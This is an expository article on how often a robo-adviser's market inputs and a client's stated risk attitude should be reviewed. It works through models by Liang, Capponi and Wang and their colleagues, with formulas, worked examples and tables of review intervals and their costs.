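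Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, derive the best strategy for an investor who faces transaction costs and can partly predict returns. She moves part of the way from her existing portfolio towards an "aim portfolio", a weighted average of today's ideal portfolio and the ones she expects to want on all future dates. A machine given 20 days of correct inputs in advance would therefore trade differently from one that received each day's inputs that morning, and it would do better.

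Trading costs also prolong the effect of old inputs. Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Portfolio Choice with Intertemporal Hedging and Transaction Costs*, finds that investors trade from the portfolio they already hold towards a target at a constant speed. *Optimal investment with transient price impact* (2018) reaches a similar result for an investor whose own orders move the price. If a review reveals that a position is much too large, a machine that trades this way should reduce it gradually, so its holdings will partly reflect the old figures until it finishes.

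Price impact is another reason to avoid large corrections. If the cost of a trade grows with the square of its size, selling $20,000 of stock at once costs 20 times as much as selling $1,000 a day for 20 days. A machine can spread the sale over the days after a review, but then it takes longer to reach the right position.

The equivalence can fail even without costs, because Proposition 1 requires knowing the actual values of p in advance, not just how p will respond to the market. Suppose p is 0.6 today and will be 0.7 tomorrow if the stock rises, but 0.5 if it falls. For the client with θ = 0.5, a machine that derives a new function each period puts 51% of her wealth into the stock today. A machine with a two-period interval has to fix U_2 today, before tomorrow's p is known. It puts in only 45%, because this leaves her with more money if the stock falls, after which holding it would bring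 no further benefit. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that when returns are correlated over time like this, only log utility makes a myopic strategy optimal. Real markets often have some such correlation, so the length of the interval could affect trades even when the expert's model is perfect.

The equivalence also fails if p changes without the machine's knowledge, because its trades then depend on when the last review took place.

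The equivalence also fails for a machine that learns from its reviews. If Wang and Wong's robo-adviser averages all the estimates of risk aversion implied by a client's scores, its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of estimates, so four times as many scores halve the error. Wang and Wong also simulated a client with a 40% chance in each round of a personal shock that made her answers less reliable. In one run, the ninth-round proposal scored 99.7% when it was based on averaging and 67.1% when it was based only on her latest answer. A client who reviews rarely and gives only one score each time will therefore get worse trades for a long time, even if neither she nor the market changes. She could avoid much of this by scoring many proposals at her first review.

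## How often should an expert update the machine's market model?

If the machine's inputs are correct, it makes the same trades however often the expert reviews it. Her review schedule therefore matters only because the true p changes while the machine keeps using the old value. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, the expert weighs the resulting losses against the cost of learning the new p.

In the model, the sizes of the stock's moves, u and d, and the expert's attitude to risk never change. At each review she learns the true p exactly, and her wealth falls from x to αx. The machine then trades on that p for m periods. That p is correct in the first period, but in the j-th the true probability can be anywhere from D_(j,d) × p to D_(j,u) × p. The lower bound falls and the upper bound rises until the next review, when both return to p. In the main example, p starts at 0.6 and each bound moves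 by 1% a period, so the true probability lies between 0.594 and 0.606 in the second period and between 0.537 and 0.669 in the twelfth.

### Judging a schedule by its worst case

Because the expert does not know how p will drift within these bounds, Liang and colleagues have her compare schedules by their minimal expected performance, her expected utility after T periods if p drifts in the most damaging way the bounds allow. They measure it with the utility function of an ideal machine that learns the true p in every period. If reviews were free, that machine's expected utility would stay at U_0(x). Dividing the minimal expected performance by U_0(x) therefore gives the share of utility left after losses from stale inputs and review costs.

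For an expert with θ above 1, the share that remains after the j-th period of an interval is f_j δ^(1−1/θ). Here δ is the constant from the forward utility function, and

f_j = C_1 / (C_1 + C_2/t)^(1/θ) + C_2 / (tC_1 + C_2)^(1/θ),

with C_1 = p^θ q^(1−θ), C_2 = (1 − p)^θ (1 − q)^(1−θ) and t = [D_j(1 − p)/(1 − D_j p)]^θ. D_j is whichever of the two bounds gives the lower f_j. If p has not moved, D_j is 1 and the share is exactly 1.

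A review multiplies wealth by α, so it multiplies CRRA utility by α^(1−1/θ). Over T periods the machine completes T/m intervals, with T/m − 1 reviews between them. Multiplying all the shares together gives

minimal expected performance / U_0(x) = K(m)^T / α^(1−1/θ),

where K(m) = (α^(1−1/θ) × product over j = 1..m of f_j δ^(1−1/θ))^(1/m).

K(m) is the average share of utility that the expert keeps per period. T appears only as its exponent, and the denominator is the same for every schedule. The interval with the highest K(m) is therefore best over any horizon that is a multiple of it. This works because every interval is a copy of the one before except for the expert's wealth, and under CRRA utility and a proportional cost her wealth does not affect the choice. (For θ below 1, utility is negative, so the worst case is the highest f_j and the best interval has the lowest K(m). Liang and colleagues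 state the rule as a maximum for every θ.)

Other models of costly information lack this property. In *Rational Inattention and Portfolio Selection*, Huang and Liu (2007) study an investor who pays for periodic news and chooses how often to receive it. They find that the best frequency can both rise and fall as the investment horizon lengthens.

### The worked example by hand

The example uses the same stock and bold investor as before (p = 0.6, q = 0.5, θ = 5), with a review cost of 0.2%. If she starts with wealth of 1, her wealth has a U_0 value of 1.971 after a rise and 0.389 after a fall.

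Suppose that in the second period after a review the true probability is 0.594. The average value is then 0.594 × 1.971 + 0.406 × 0.389 = 1.329. The ideal machine's utility function is scaled by 0.9404 in this slightly worse market, which gives 1.329 × 0.9404 = 1.2498. The expert started with 1.25, so she has lost 0.013%. If the probability had risen to 0.606 instead, she would have lost 0.012%. Downward drift is worse than upward drift throughout the example because it leaves a heavily indebted investor with too much stock.

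The loss is 0.054% in the third period, about four times as large as in the second, and 0.125% in the fourth. A review costs 0.2% of wealth, which is 0.16% in the same units after multiplying by 1 − 1/θ = 0.8. Over 12 periods with m = 3, the expert pays for three reviews and loses 0.068% to drift in each of four intervals. The total loss is about 0.75%, so she keeps 0.993 of her utility.

The table gives Liang and colleagues' results for 12 and 48 periods. The last column, calculated from the same formula, converts the 12-period result into money. It shows how much of $100,000 the expert would give up at the start to have the ideal machine with free reviews.

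| Review interval m | Minimal expected performance, T = 12 | Minimal expected performance, T = 48 | Equivalent loss on $100,000, T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | $2,180 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.96 | $1,090 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.97 | $930 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.96 | $1,120 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | $2,130 |
| 8 | – | 0.88 | – |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.73 | $9,330 |
| 24 | – | 0.23 | – |
| 48 | – | 0.003 | – |

Reviewing the model every three periods is best over both horizons. Reviewing it every two or four periods would cost her less than $200 more over 12 periods, while leaving the machine alone for all 12 would cost ten times as much as the best schedule. Without a review for 48 periods, almost none of her wealth remains. In the worst case, p falls below 0.5 after 19 periods, so the stock is expected to lose money from then on, but the machine still holds 3.84 times her wealth in it.

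The expert can find the best interval without comparing whole schedules. She should wait as long as the next period's loss would be smaller than the average cost per period so far, including the cost of the review. On $100,000, the average cost after two periods is $108 per period and a third period would lose $68, so she waits. After three periods the average is $95 and a fourth would lose $156, so she reviews.

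### A cube root and a square root

Liang and colleagues find the best interval by calculating K(m) for each m. An approximation that is not in their paper makes it easier to see what the interval depends on.

It is easiest to measure drift in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the log-odds have moved by z since the last review, the share of utility that remains after one period is exactly

(1 − w + we^z) / (1 − w + we^(θz))^(1/θ), where w = C_1/(C_1 + C_2).

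The number w measures how heavily the machine is betting on a rise. It equals q times the expert's wealth after a rise, divided by her wealth today, and in the example it is 0.884. For small z, the logarithm of the numerator is about wz + ½w(1 − w)z², and that of the denominator is about wz + ½θw(1 − w)z². The terms in z cancel, because a small error around the best position costs almost nothing. Subtracting the rest, and dividing by 1 − 1/θ to convert utility into wealth, gives

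loss ≈ ½θw(1 − w)z², as a share of wealth.

In the worst case, the log-odds move by the same amount s in the same direction every period, so j periods after the first the loss is about ½θw(1 − w)s²j². The average over an interval then grows with m², while the review cost per period, (1 − α)/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest at about

m = ¼ + [3(1 − α) / (θw(1 − w)s²)]^(1/3).

In the example, θw(1 − w) is 0.514 and s is about 0.025. The formula gives 2.9, and the exact answer is 3.

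The worst case is a peculiar kind of drift, since p moves as far as it can in the same direction every time. If the log-odds instead move up or down at random, with a typical step of s, the moves partly cancel. The expected value of z² is then js² instead of j²s², and the best interval becomes

m = 2 × [(1 − α) / (θw(1 − w)s²)]^(1/2).

With the same numbers, this gives 5.0 periods. An expert who expects a steady trend should therefore review every three periods, and one who expects random moves of the same size every five. To double the interval, the review cost must rise eightfold under the cube-root rule and fourfold under the square-root rule. If drift becomes twice as fast, the interval shrinks by about 37% under the cube-root rule and by half under the square-root rule.

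Under random drift, when the best interval between reviews covers many periods, choosing one twice or half as long raises the total cost by only 25%. Under steady drift, an interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by 67%, and one half as long raises it by 42%. An expert who is unsure how p drifts therefore has some reason to review a little too often.

A square root can also arise for another reason. *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) studies when networked devices should refresh their copies of a changing model. In that setting, the loss is at most a multiple of the accumulated drift, not its square, and the drift to tolerate before a refresh grows with the square root of the refresh cost. Trading losses grow more slowly at first because the machine begins each interval at its best position.

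Experiments on retraining forecasting models give some evidence that an intermediate interval works best. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) finds that point forecasts were most accurate with retraining every three to four weeks on one set of sales data and every eight to ten weeks on another. For forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, the best intervals were about two and four weeks. An expert who supplies probabilities is closer to this second type of forecast.

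Results from financial and energy markets are less clear. *QuantBench* (2025) tested trading models on US shares from 2021 to 2023, updating them every 3, 6 or 12 months or not at all. Updating every three months did best and never updating did worst. The best interval could be shorter, because three months was the shortest tested, or longer, because the comparison did not subtract the extra computing cost. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) compared weekly and monthly retraining for bids in the German market for reserve power. Revenue hardly changed, and for some models it fell. The new data made up at most a seventh of the dataset, so retraining added little new information.

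### Do cautious experts review more often?

Liang and colleagues report that a more risk-averse expert typically reviews more often, but that the effect reverses when she is already very risk-averse or when p is close to q. Both patterns follow from the term θw(1 − w).

This term measures how strongly the right position responds to a change in the log-odds. When θ is small, a higher θ makes the investor respond more, so she loses more from stale inputs. When θ is large, her position is already close to the size at which one fall would bankrupt her, so a moderate change in p barely alters it. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the term peaks at a θ of about 3.8. The table gives the best interval for several kinds of expert, with the same 0.2% cost and 1% bounds.

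| Risk tolerance θ | Relative risk aversion 1/θ | θw(1 − w) | Best interval m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7 | 0.03 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 4 |

Lowering θ from 10 to 4 makes the expert more cautious and shortens the interval between her reviews, but lowering it further lengthens the interval again. The estimates pooled by Elminejad and colleagues put most people's θ between 0.14 and 1, well below the value at which the interval is shortest. With q = 0.5, θ = 1 would lie above that value only if p exceeded about 0.82, which would require an implausibly good stock. Among ordinary investors, the more cautious ones should therefore review less often. Huang and Liu reach the same conclusion in a model where the investor chooses both the frequency and the accuracy of her news, and a more risk-averse investor chooses less frequent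 news.

When p is close to q, the effect reverses because the peak moves to a higher θ as p approaches q. The peak is at about θ = 1.8 when p is 0.7 and at 7.7 when p is 0.55, so near q most experts are on the side where caution lengthens the interval. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to the small amount of stock the expert holds, which they say makes a new p unimportant. But new information changes her trades most when she holds no stock. At p = q = 0.5, the expert with θ = 5 holds none, yet if p rises by 1%, to 0.505, she should put 25% of her wealth into stock. At p = 0.6, a 1% rise changes her ideal position by only 12% of her wealth.

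The paper's maps of the best interval support this reading. As the review cost rises, the range of p and θ where reviews are still worth paying for shrinks to a narrow band around p = q. If new information were unimportant there, that band would disappear first.

### Reviewing every period, or never

The expert should review in every period if one period of stale input would cost more than a review. In the worked example, one stale period costs 0.017% of wealth, or $17 on $100,000, so a review that costs less than that is worth doing every time the machine trades.

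At the other extreme, she should never review if p hardly moves. Suppose p never strays more than 1% from its initial value. Then she loses at most $17 in each period after the first. A review removes that loss for one period but costs $200, so it can never pay for itself.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) derives a similar limit for predictive models with a fixed end date. Let L be the largest possible difference in performance, at any time, between two models trained one period apart. With T periods in total, going from r retrainings to r + 1 improves the result by at most L(T − r)². Once this bound is less than the cost of retraining, no further retraining is worthwhile. If even LT² is less than the cost, it is best to keep the original model. Retraining is therefore harder to justify for a model that will soon go out of use, because the gains have little time to add up.

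Between the extremes, greater uncertainty usually shortens the interval. Liang and colleagues show this for an increase in uncertainty that lowers every f_j after the first by the same proportion. But an increase that affects only the periods soon after a review can lengthen the interval.

Suppose, in the worked example, that p can move as far in one period as it previously could in three, and then can't move further until the fifth period. The second, third and fourth periods after a review now each lose up to 0.156% of wealth. The average cost is 0.171% a period with m = 3 and 0.167% with m = 4, so the best interval rises from three periods to four. Reviewing more often would not protect the expert from the early jump, because p can jump again as soon as the machine starts using a new figure. She does better to review less often, since she then pays for fewer reviews and faces fewer jumps.

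If an expert's estimates go stale almost at once, for example because they depend on the latest news, she might benefit more from finding inputs that last longer than from changing her update schedule.

### Estimating p by counting rises

Liang and colleagues also replace the worst case with a specific rule for how p changes. The expert has seen the stock rise in N_u of N past periods, so she estimates p as N_u/N. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed record most probable. If her estimate starts at p_1, it becomes (Np_1 + 1)/(N + 1) after one more rise, or Np_1/(N + 1) after a fall. Liang and colleagues treat each new estimate as the true probability for the next period. Between reviews, the machine keeps using p_1.

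This example uses u = 1.3, d = 0.8 and θ = 3, with a review cost of 0.4%. The expert begins with $10,000 and pays for the first assessment, which leaves $9,960. The comparison of review intervals of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 periods uses 100 million simulations, each 12 periods long. As the interval grows, expected performance again rises and then falls. The best interval is longer when the initial estimate rests on more past observations, because one more rise or fall then changes the estimate less.

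The square-root rule suggests that the best interval between reviews grows in proportion to N, the number of past observations. After N observations, one more typically moves the log-odds by 1/(N√(p(1 − p))), which replaces s in the rule, and upward and downward moves balance on average. If the initial estimate is 0.6, the interval is roughly N/9, so an expert with 27 past observations should review every three periods and one with 54 every six.

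This example shows how the trade-off works without a worst case, but it is a poor example of human review. A program can count rises and falls after every trade at almost no cost, so nobody should pay an expert 0.4% of their wealth to do it. The expert's time is better spent on information that the program can't collect, such as a change in regulation that moves p further than a count of past rises would show.

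### How well do the assumptions hold up?

The investor in the main example (θ = 5) borrows heavily, which affects her losses more than her schedule. An investor with θ = 0.5 is about a quarter as sensitive to drift, but because of the cube root, this only lengthens the interval from three periods to four. If she leaves her machine alone for 12 periods, the worst case costs her about 2.2% of her wealth, compared with 9.3% for the investor with θ = 5. The exact schedule therefore matters less for ordinary investors.

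A period in the example is also closer to a year than to a day, so its answer of three periods is little guide for a machine that trades daily. The approximation is easier to apply in calendar time. When trading periods are short, the yearly loss from a stale input is about θ/2 times the square of the change in the stock's Sharpe ratio. Suppose the Sharpe ratio changes at random by about 0.2 over a year. For a stock with 20% volatility, that changes the expected yearly return by four percentage points. With a review cost of 0.2%, an investor with θ = 0.5 should then review every seven or eight months, and one with θ = 5 every two to three months. Trading more often would not change these figures, because the inputs go stale at the same speed.

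If each review instead costs a fixed $200, the best interval depends on the size of the account and changes as the account grows or shrinks. The horizon can also matter again. For a $10 million account, the cost is 0.002% of wealth, so under the square-root rule the investor with θ = 0.5 should review about every three weeks.

One review can update the inputs for several stocks. If ten stocks drift independently and are equally attractive, the losses from stale inputs are about ten times as large as for one stock. If the review still costs $200, the square-root interval falls from seven or eight months to between two and three. But if the expert has to study each stock separately and the cost also rises tenfold, the interval stays the same.

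Acting on a review costs money too. In *Optimal Price Setting With Observation and Menu Costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2011), a firm pays to check whether its price is still right and pays again if it changes the price, so it may review the price and leave it alone. An expert whose machine pays to trade could reasonably do the same after finding a small change in p. In the model of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, the machine always moves to its new ideal position for free.

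The most doubtful assumption is that a review reveals the true p. Rogers (2001), in *The relaxed investor and parameter uncertainty*, finds that an investor who can change her portfolio only at fixed intervals typically loses little from this restriction, and loses more from not knowing the market's true parameters. Her portfolio stays untouched between those dates, whereas a machine keeps trading between reviews, but the finding suggests that a review's accuracy may matter more than its timing.

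An imperfect review does not necessarily change the best interval. If each new estimate has an error of the same typical size, unrelated to later drift, the error adds the same expected loss to every period under any schedule. The square-root rule then gives the same interval as before, although each review is worth less. If the old estimate has probably drifted by less than the error in the new one, combining the two would be safer than replacing the old one.

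The model also assumes that p returns to its original value at every review. In the worst case with m = 3, p falls from 0.6 to 0.588 over the interval and then returns to 0.6. In a real market, a review would not reverse the decline. If p kept falling by 1% a period, it would be 0.582 at the first review, where the investor with θ = 5 is about 30% more sensitive to drift. The approximation would still give an interval of about three periods, so the timing of the first few reviews would hardly change. But the stock would be less attractive at each review, however often the expert checked.

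*Trading with the Devil* (2025) describes a real decline of this kind. It tested a trading strategy based on TimesFM, a large pre-trained model for forecasting time series, and retrained the model every week on the latest 12 months of data. The strategy's returns still declined gradually. The paper attributes this to other traders adopting similar methods, although the model's publication caused no sudden drop. Weekly retraining could not restore the lost advantage, so an expert in this case should use her review to decide whether the machine should keep trading at all. Liang and colleagues' model includes that choice only as p falling to q.

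## How often should a client restate her attitude to risk?

An expert who pays for a review learns the true probability from it. A robo-adviser's client may pay nothing for a review, but she can report her attitude to risk incorrectly. In the model of Capponi and colleagues, these errors make very frequent reviews harmful even when the reviews are free.

### Personal shocks and distorted reports

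The client's true risk aversion is the product of three factors, which reflect her age, the economy and her personal circumstances. The personal factor is the only one the agent cannot update between reviews. In each period, this factor stays the same with probability 1 − p_ε. Otherwise, a shock multiplies it by exp(σ_ε W − σ_ε²/2), where W is a standard normal random number.

In the paper's example, a period is a month, p_ε is 0.05 and σ_ε is 0.64. A shock therefore arrives every 20 months on average. It raises her risk aversion by 55% if W is 1 and cuts it by 57% if W is −1. The shocks have no trend, so the adviser's best guess between reviews is that her risk aversion has not changed.

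At a review the client reports her true risk aversion multiplied by

exp(−β × average surprise),

where a surprise is one month's market return minus its expected value, and the average runs over the m months since the last review. The number β measures how strongly recent returns affect her. With volatility of 20% a year, a typical monthly surprise is 5.8 percentage points. If β is 4 and she reviews monthly, a typical bad month makes her overstate her risk aversion by 26%, and a typical good month makes her understate it by 21%. The bad month has the larger effect, which Capponi and colleagues intend as a form of loss aversion.

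If she reviews every m months, good and bad surprises partly cancel, and the typical size of the average surprise shrinks by a factor of √m. With four months between reviews, it is 2.9 points, so a typical bad stretch makes her overstate her risk aversion by only 12%.

### Measuring how well the portfolio fits

The stock position is roughly proportional to risk tolerance. Capponi and colleagues therefore measure personalisation by the average relative error in the tolerance the adviser uses:

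R = E[ average over all periods of |(1/γ − 1/γ*) / (1/γ*)| ],

where γ* is the client's true risk aversion and γ is the adviser's figure. A value of zero is a perfect fit. A value of 0.12 means that the machine's stock position typically differs from the right one by about 12%. For a client who should have 60% of her wealth in stocks, that is about seven percentage points.

Age and the economy cancel out of the ratio γ*/γ, which leaves the distortion at the last review and any shocks since then. If there has been no shock, the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation βσ/√m, where σ is monthly volatility. One shock adds σ_ε² to its variance. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, and small changes in the logarithm are close to relative changes. This leads to the paper's approximation:

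R ≈ √(2/π) × [ (1 − s) × βσ/√m + s × √(β²σ²/m + σ_ε²) ], with s = (m − 1)p_ε/2.

Here s is roughly the chance that a shock has occurred since the last review, averaged over the interval. A longer interval reduces the distortion but raises s.

Capponi and colleagues prove that one value of m minimises this expression. If β is zero, the client's reports are accurate and she should review in every period. If p_ε is zero, her circumstances never change and she should never review again. Otherwise, the best interval lengthens as β or market volatility rises, and shortens as shocks become larger or more frequent.

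The table applies the formula to the paper's example. The last column is an additional calculation, explained below.

| Months between reviews | Error, β = 4 | Error, β = 1 | Approximate yearly loss on $100,000, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.046 | $180 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.045 | $120 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.051 | $130 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.060 | $160 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.070 | $190 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.080 | $220 |
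| 12 | 0.180 | 0.150 | $470 |

The best interval is four months for the client with β = 4 and two months for the one with β = 1. Without the approximation, the errors for β = 4 are 0.127 at three months, 0.123 at four and 0.124 at five, so four months is still best.

When shocks are much larger than distortions, the best interval is close to

m = [βσ / (p_ε σ_ε)]^(2/3).

This shortcut, which is not in the paper, gives an interval of 3.7 months for β = 4 and 1.5 months for β = 1. Doubling β lengthens the interval by about 59%, and doubling the frequency of shocks shortens it by 37%.

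As support from industry practice, Capponi and colleagues quote Wealthfront as saying that it limits clients to one risk-score change a month and encourages anyone who attempts more than three in a year to try another investment manager. Three changes a year is one every four months, which matches the result for β = 4. But this is weak confirmation, because they chose that value of β to illustrate the model. They outline how a firm could estimate β from brokerage records, by comparing market returns with the changes that similar investors later made to their portfolios, but do not estimate it themselves.

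### Large errors and small ones

Under the measure R, an error of 50% is five times as bad as an error of 10%. For an investor who dislikes variance, it is about 25 times as bad, because the loss from a wrong position grows with the square of the error. In the paper's market, stocks are expected to earn 10% a year more than cash. If the right stock share is 60%, an error of 10% costs about $30 a year on $100,000, and an error of 50% costs about $750.

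The last column of the table uses this squared loss for a client whose right share is 60% when she reports. Personal shocks now matter more, because they cause the largest errors. The best interval falls from four months to two for β = 4, and from two months to one for β = 1. The differences are small, however. Any interval from one to five months costs the client with β = 4 less than $200 a year, while reviewing once a year costs about $470.

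Capponi and colleagues also consider a measure based on the stock positions themselves. In their numerical examples, the best interval under this measure is at least as long as the best one under R. Their machine plans ahead, so distortions it expects in the client's future reports affect its position today, and less frequent reviews reduce these distortions too. The measure also counts relative errors without squaring them.

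### Does a longer gap really remove the distortion?

The case for waiting depends on the client reacting to the average surprise since her last review. If the market falls 20 points short of expectations in one month, a client with β = 4 who reviews monthly reports more than twice her true risk aversion. If the same shortfall builds up over a year and she reviews annually, the average monthly surprise is only 1.7 points and she overstates her risk aversion by 7%, even though she has lost about the same amount of money.

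She might instead react to the latest month, however long ago she last reported. A longer gap would leave the distortion unchanged and only allow more time for shocks. With β = 4, the error would rise from 0.184 under monthly reviews to 0.211 under four-monthly ones, so monthly reviews would be better. If she reacted to the total surprise since her last review, waiting would make her reports worse, and the error at four months would be about 0.39. Capponi and colleagues base their assumption on myopic loss aversion, the idea that people react more strongly to losses when they evaluate their investments often. Experiments on the frequency of feedback have tested this idea, but how people behave when they see returns more often does not show which past returns they have in mind when they fill in a questionnaire.

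Even if the assumption is right, the adviser may not need to wait. It sees the same market returns as the client, so if it knows β it can calculate the distortion and remove it from her report. It would then know her true risk aversion at every review, and monthly reviews would be best. An imperfect estimate of β would also help. If β is 4 and the adviser believes it is 3, correcting the report leaves a distortion of strength 1, and the best interval under R falls from four months to two.

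Capponi and colleagues offer a reading in which the adviser cannot make this correction. The adviser proposes a portfolio that suits the client, and she overrides it because of recent returns. Her distorted figure is then an instruction that the adviser has to follow. Reviewing less often protects her because it gives her fewer chances to override the adviser. An adviser that wants to use the model therefore needs to decide whether to treat an answer given after a crash as evidence about the client or as an order from her.

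The same question arises when the client's true risk aversion changes with the economy. In the paper's model, stocks offer a better return for their risk in recessions, when many clients want to hold fewer of them. Its simulations follow portfolios for ten years, with 60% in stocks during periods of growth. A client who cut her stock holding to 42% in recessions earned an average of 5.3% a year, compared with 6.1% for one who stayed at 60%. In both cases, the worst 1% of outcomes were ten-year losses of about 12% or more. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the adviser encourage clients to keep a fixed mix. A perfect personalisation score would not reflect the advantage of a fixed mix, because the adviser gets that score by following the client into a portfolio with lower returns.

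### Setting a limit on the gap

Liang and colleagues assume that the client reports her risk tolerance, θ, accurately. They call for reviews because both θ and the probability of a rise, p, drift afterwards, and the machine can't act on new values of either until the next review. Her limit, κ, applies to the resulting gap between the machine's stock position and the ideal one, measured as a share of her wealth.

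As in the expert's problem, p and θ can move anywhere within bounds that widen until the next review. The single-period position is G(p, θ)/(u − d), where G is the formula introduced earlier. When p exceeds q, the position rises with both p and θ, so the largest gap must occur when both are at their upper bounds or both at their lower bounds. The largest possible gap in a period is therefore the greater of

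[G(upper p, upper θ) − G(p, θ)] / (u − d) and [G(p, θ) − G(lower p, lower θ)] / (u − d).

This gap grows with every period since the last review. Liang and colleagues define the best schedule as the first m for which the gap exceeds κ.

Suppose p = 0.6, u = 1.15, d = 0.9, θ = 5 and κ = 0.3. Then q is 0.4, G is 2.394 and the machine holds 9.58 times the client's wealth in stock. Let the upper bounds on p and θ grow by 1% a period while the lower bounds stay at their initial values. In the seventh period, p could be as high as 0.637 and θ as high as 5.31. The ideal position would then be 9.85 times her wealth, a gap of 0.277. In the eighth period, p could reach 0.643 and θ 5.36, and the gap would be 0.303, just over the limit.

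The definition therefore gives m = 8. But a machine reviewed every eight periods still trades on the old inputs in the eighth, when the gap can exceed 0.3. To keep the client within the limit she chose, the review must come after seven periods. In general, the definition gives a value one period too long, so the client should subtract one.

The example also assumes that the inputs can only rise. If both can fall by 1% a period, the gap exceeds 0.3 in the fifth period, so the client should review every four periods. Downward drift widens the gap more here because the position is close to its ceiling, which is ten times wealth for this stock. For the same reason, the gap from upward drift can never exceed 0.42. With κ = 0.5 and only upward drift, the rule would never require this heavily indebted client to review.

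For a client with θ = 0.5, the machine holds 1.67 times her wealth in the same stock. Drift in either direction breaks her limit in the sixth period, so she should review every five periods. A gap of 30% of wealth is large for her. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a stock volatility of 20% a year, it costs the equivalent of about 0.36% of her wealth a year, while a gap of 10% costs about 0.04%. A client who doesn't know what κ to choose could start from the yearly loss she would accept.

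### Market drift and preference drift

In their numerical analysis, Liang and colleagues find that the schedule is more sensitive to uncertainty about the market than to uncertainty about the client's preferences. In the example with θ = 5, an upward drift of 1% a period breaches the limit in the eleventh period if only p drifts, and in the twenty-ninth if only θ does.

This happens because G depends on θ multiplied by ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)]. A 1% rise in θ increases this product by 1%, while a 1% rise in p, from 0.6 to 0.606, increases it by about 3%.

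Most of the reviews in this example are needed to get the client's approval for new market estimates. If the robo-adviser could update those estimates without her approval, the interval between reviews would rise from seven periods to 28.

But equal percentages may not be a fair comparison, because a person's risk tolerance can change by far more than 1% when she loses her job or has a child. The typical upward shock in Capponi and colleagues' example raises risk aversion by 55%, which changes the position in this market as much as a fall in p from 0.60 to 0.53. Such a shock also arrives all at once, whereas the bounds in Liang and colleagues' model widen gradually. To cover a job loss in the second period, the bounds must be wide from that period on, and the rule then requires a review in every period. A client whose main risk is a rare, large change would do better to report it when it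 happens.

### Why volatility lengthens the interval

Both papers conclude that clients should review less often when the market is more volatile, even though that is when many people feel the need to check.

In Capponi and colleagues' model, volatility makes the client's reports less reliable. Larger surprises distort the reports more, so the distortions take more months to average out. With β = 4, raising volatility from 20% to 40% a year lengthens the best interval from four months to seven. The size of her stock position does not affect the best interval, because R measures relative errors.

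In Liang and colleagues' model, the client reports accurately in any market. Volatility matters because the machine holds less stock when each price move is larger, so a given change in p or θ shifts the position by less. If the stock rises 30% or falls 20%, instead of rising 15% or falling 10%, q stays at 0.4, but the client with θ = 0.5 holds 83% of her wealth in stock instead of 167%. All gaps are half as large, so with the same 1% drift and κ = 0.3, the gap exceeds the limit in the ninth period instead of the sixth.

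This second result depends on measuring the gap in money. A gap of 15% of wealth in the more volatile stock exposes the client to the same risk as a gap of 30% in the less volatile one. If she set her limit in terms of risk, by multiplying the gap by u − d, volatility would cancel out and the interval would not change.

Neither paper models p_ε or the drift bounds as rising with volatility. If people also lose their jobs in a crash, personal shocks and distorted reports occur together, and they have opposite effects on the interval. By the two-thirds rule, if volatility and the frequency of shocks both double, the best interval does not change.

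### Scoring proposals instead of stating a number

Wang and Wong also let the client decide when to reassess her preferences, which she does by starting a new session. In their method she scores proposals instead of stating a number. This matters for the review interval because it changes how much a single review can reveal.

Most of their analysis uses exponential utility, under which the best amount of stock is

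ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)] / (γ(u − d)),

where γ is the client's risk aversion. Each γ corresponds to one position, so learning which position she wants reveals her γ. The adviser also assumes that she is somewhat undecided. It represents her preferences as a probability distribution over a range of positions, with its peak at her ideal one. A parameter for indecision controls how widely the distribution spreads.

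The adviser proposes the position at the peak of the distribution implied by its current guess of γ. The client's score is based on the ratio of the density under her true distribution to the density under the adviser's guess, both taken at that position. Wang and Wong divide this ratio by its largest value over the whole range, so a perfect guess scores 100% and the score falls as the guess moves away from the truth. They adapted the idea from rejection sampling, which generates random numbers from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easier one and accepting each draw with a certain probability. In their version, the adviser observes the acceptance probability and uses it to infer the unknown distribution.

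One score usually fits two values of γ, one above the guess and one below it. If the client also says whether the proposal is too cautious or too bold, only one value remains, so a single round would be enough if her answers were perfectly accurate.

Wang and Wong model inaccurate answers by adding independent random errors, which average zero, to the values of γ that the scores imply. An adviser that uses only the latest score needs 1/P rounds on average, where P is the chance that one noisy answer leads to an acceptable proposal. If the adviser instead averages all the implied values, the chance of acceptance approaches 100% as the rounds accumulate.

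The published simulations compare the two methods in two runs. If the client accepted the first proposal that scored at least 92%, the threshold in another of the paper's examples, averaging would have taken four rounds in one run and five in the other. Using only the latest score would have taken six and three, respectively. A client who stops as soon as she is satisfied may therefore not benefit from averaging. Wang and Wong tested the method only on simulated clients, so it is not clear how many rounds a person would tolerate or how closely her scores would follow the formula.

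The formula itself penalizes a proposal with too little stock more than one with too much. In one of the paper's examples, the stock rises 15% with probability 0.7 and otherwise falls 10%, and the client's risk aversion lies between 3 and 7. A proposal based on a risk aversion of 5 would score about 93% with a client whose true figure is 6, although it gives her 20% too much stock. It would score only 85% with a client whose true figure is 4.5, although it gives her just 10% too little. With a threshold of 92%, the first client accepts and the second asks for another proposal. The session is therefore more likely to end early with too much risk than with too little. The paper notes that the scores are not symmetric but does not discuss this consequence.

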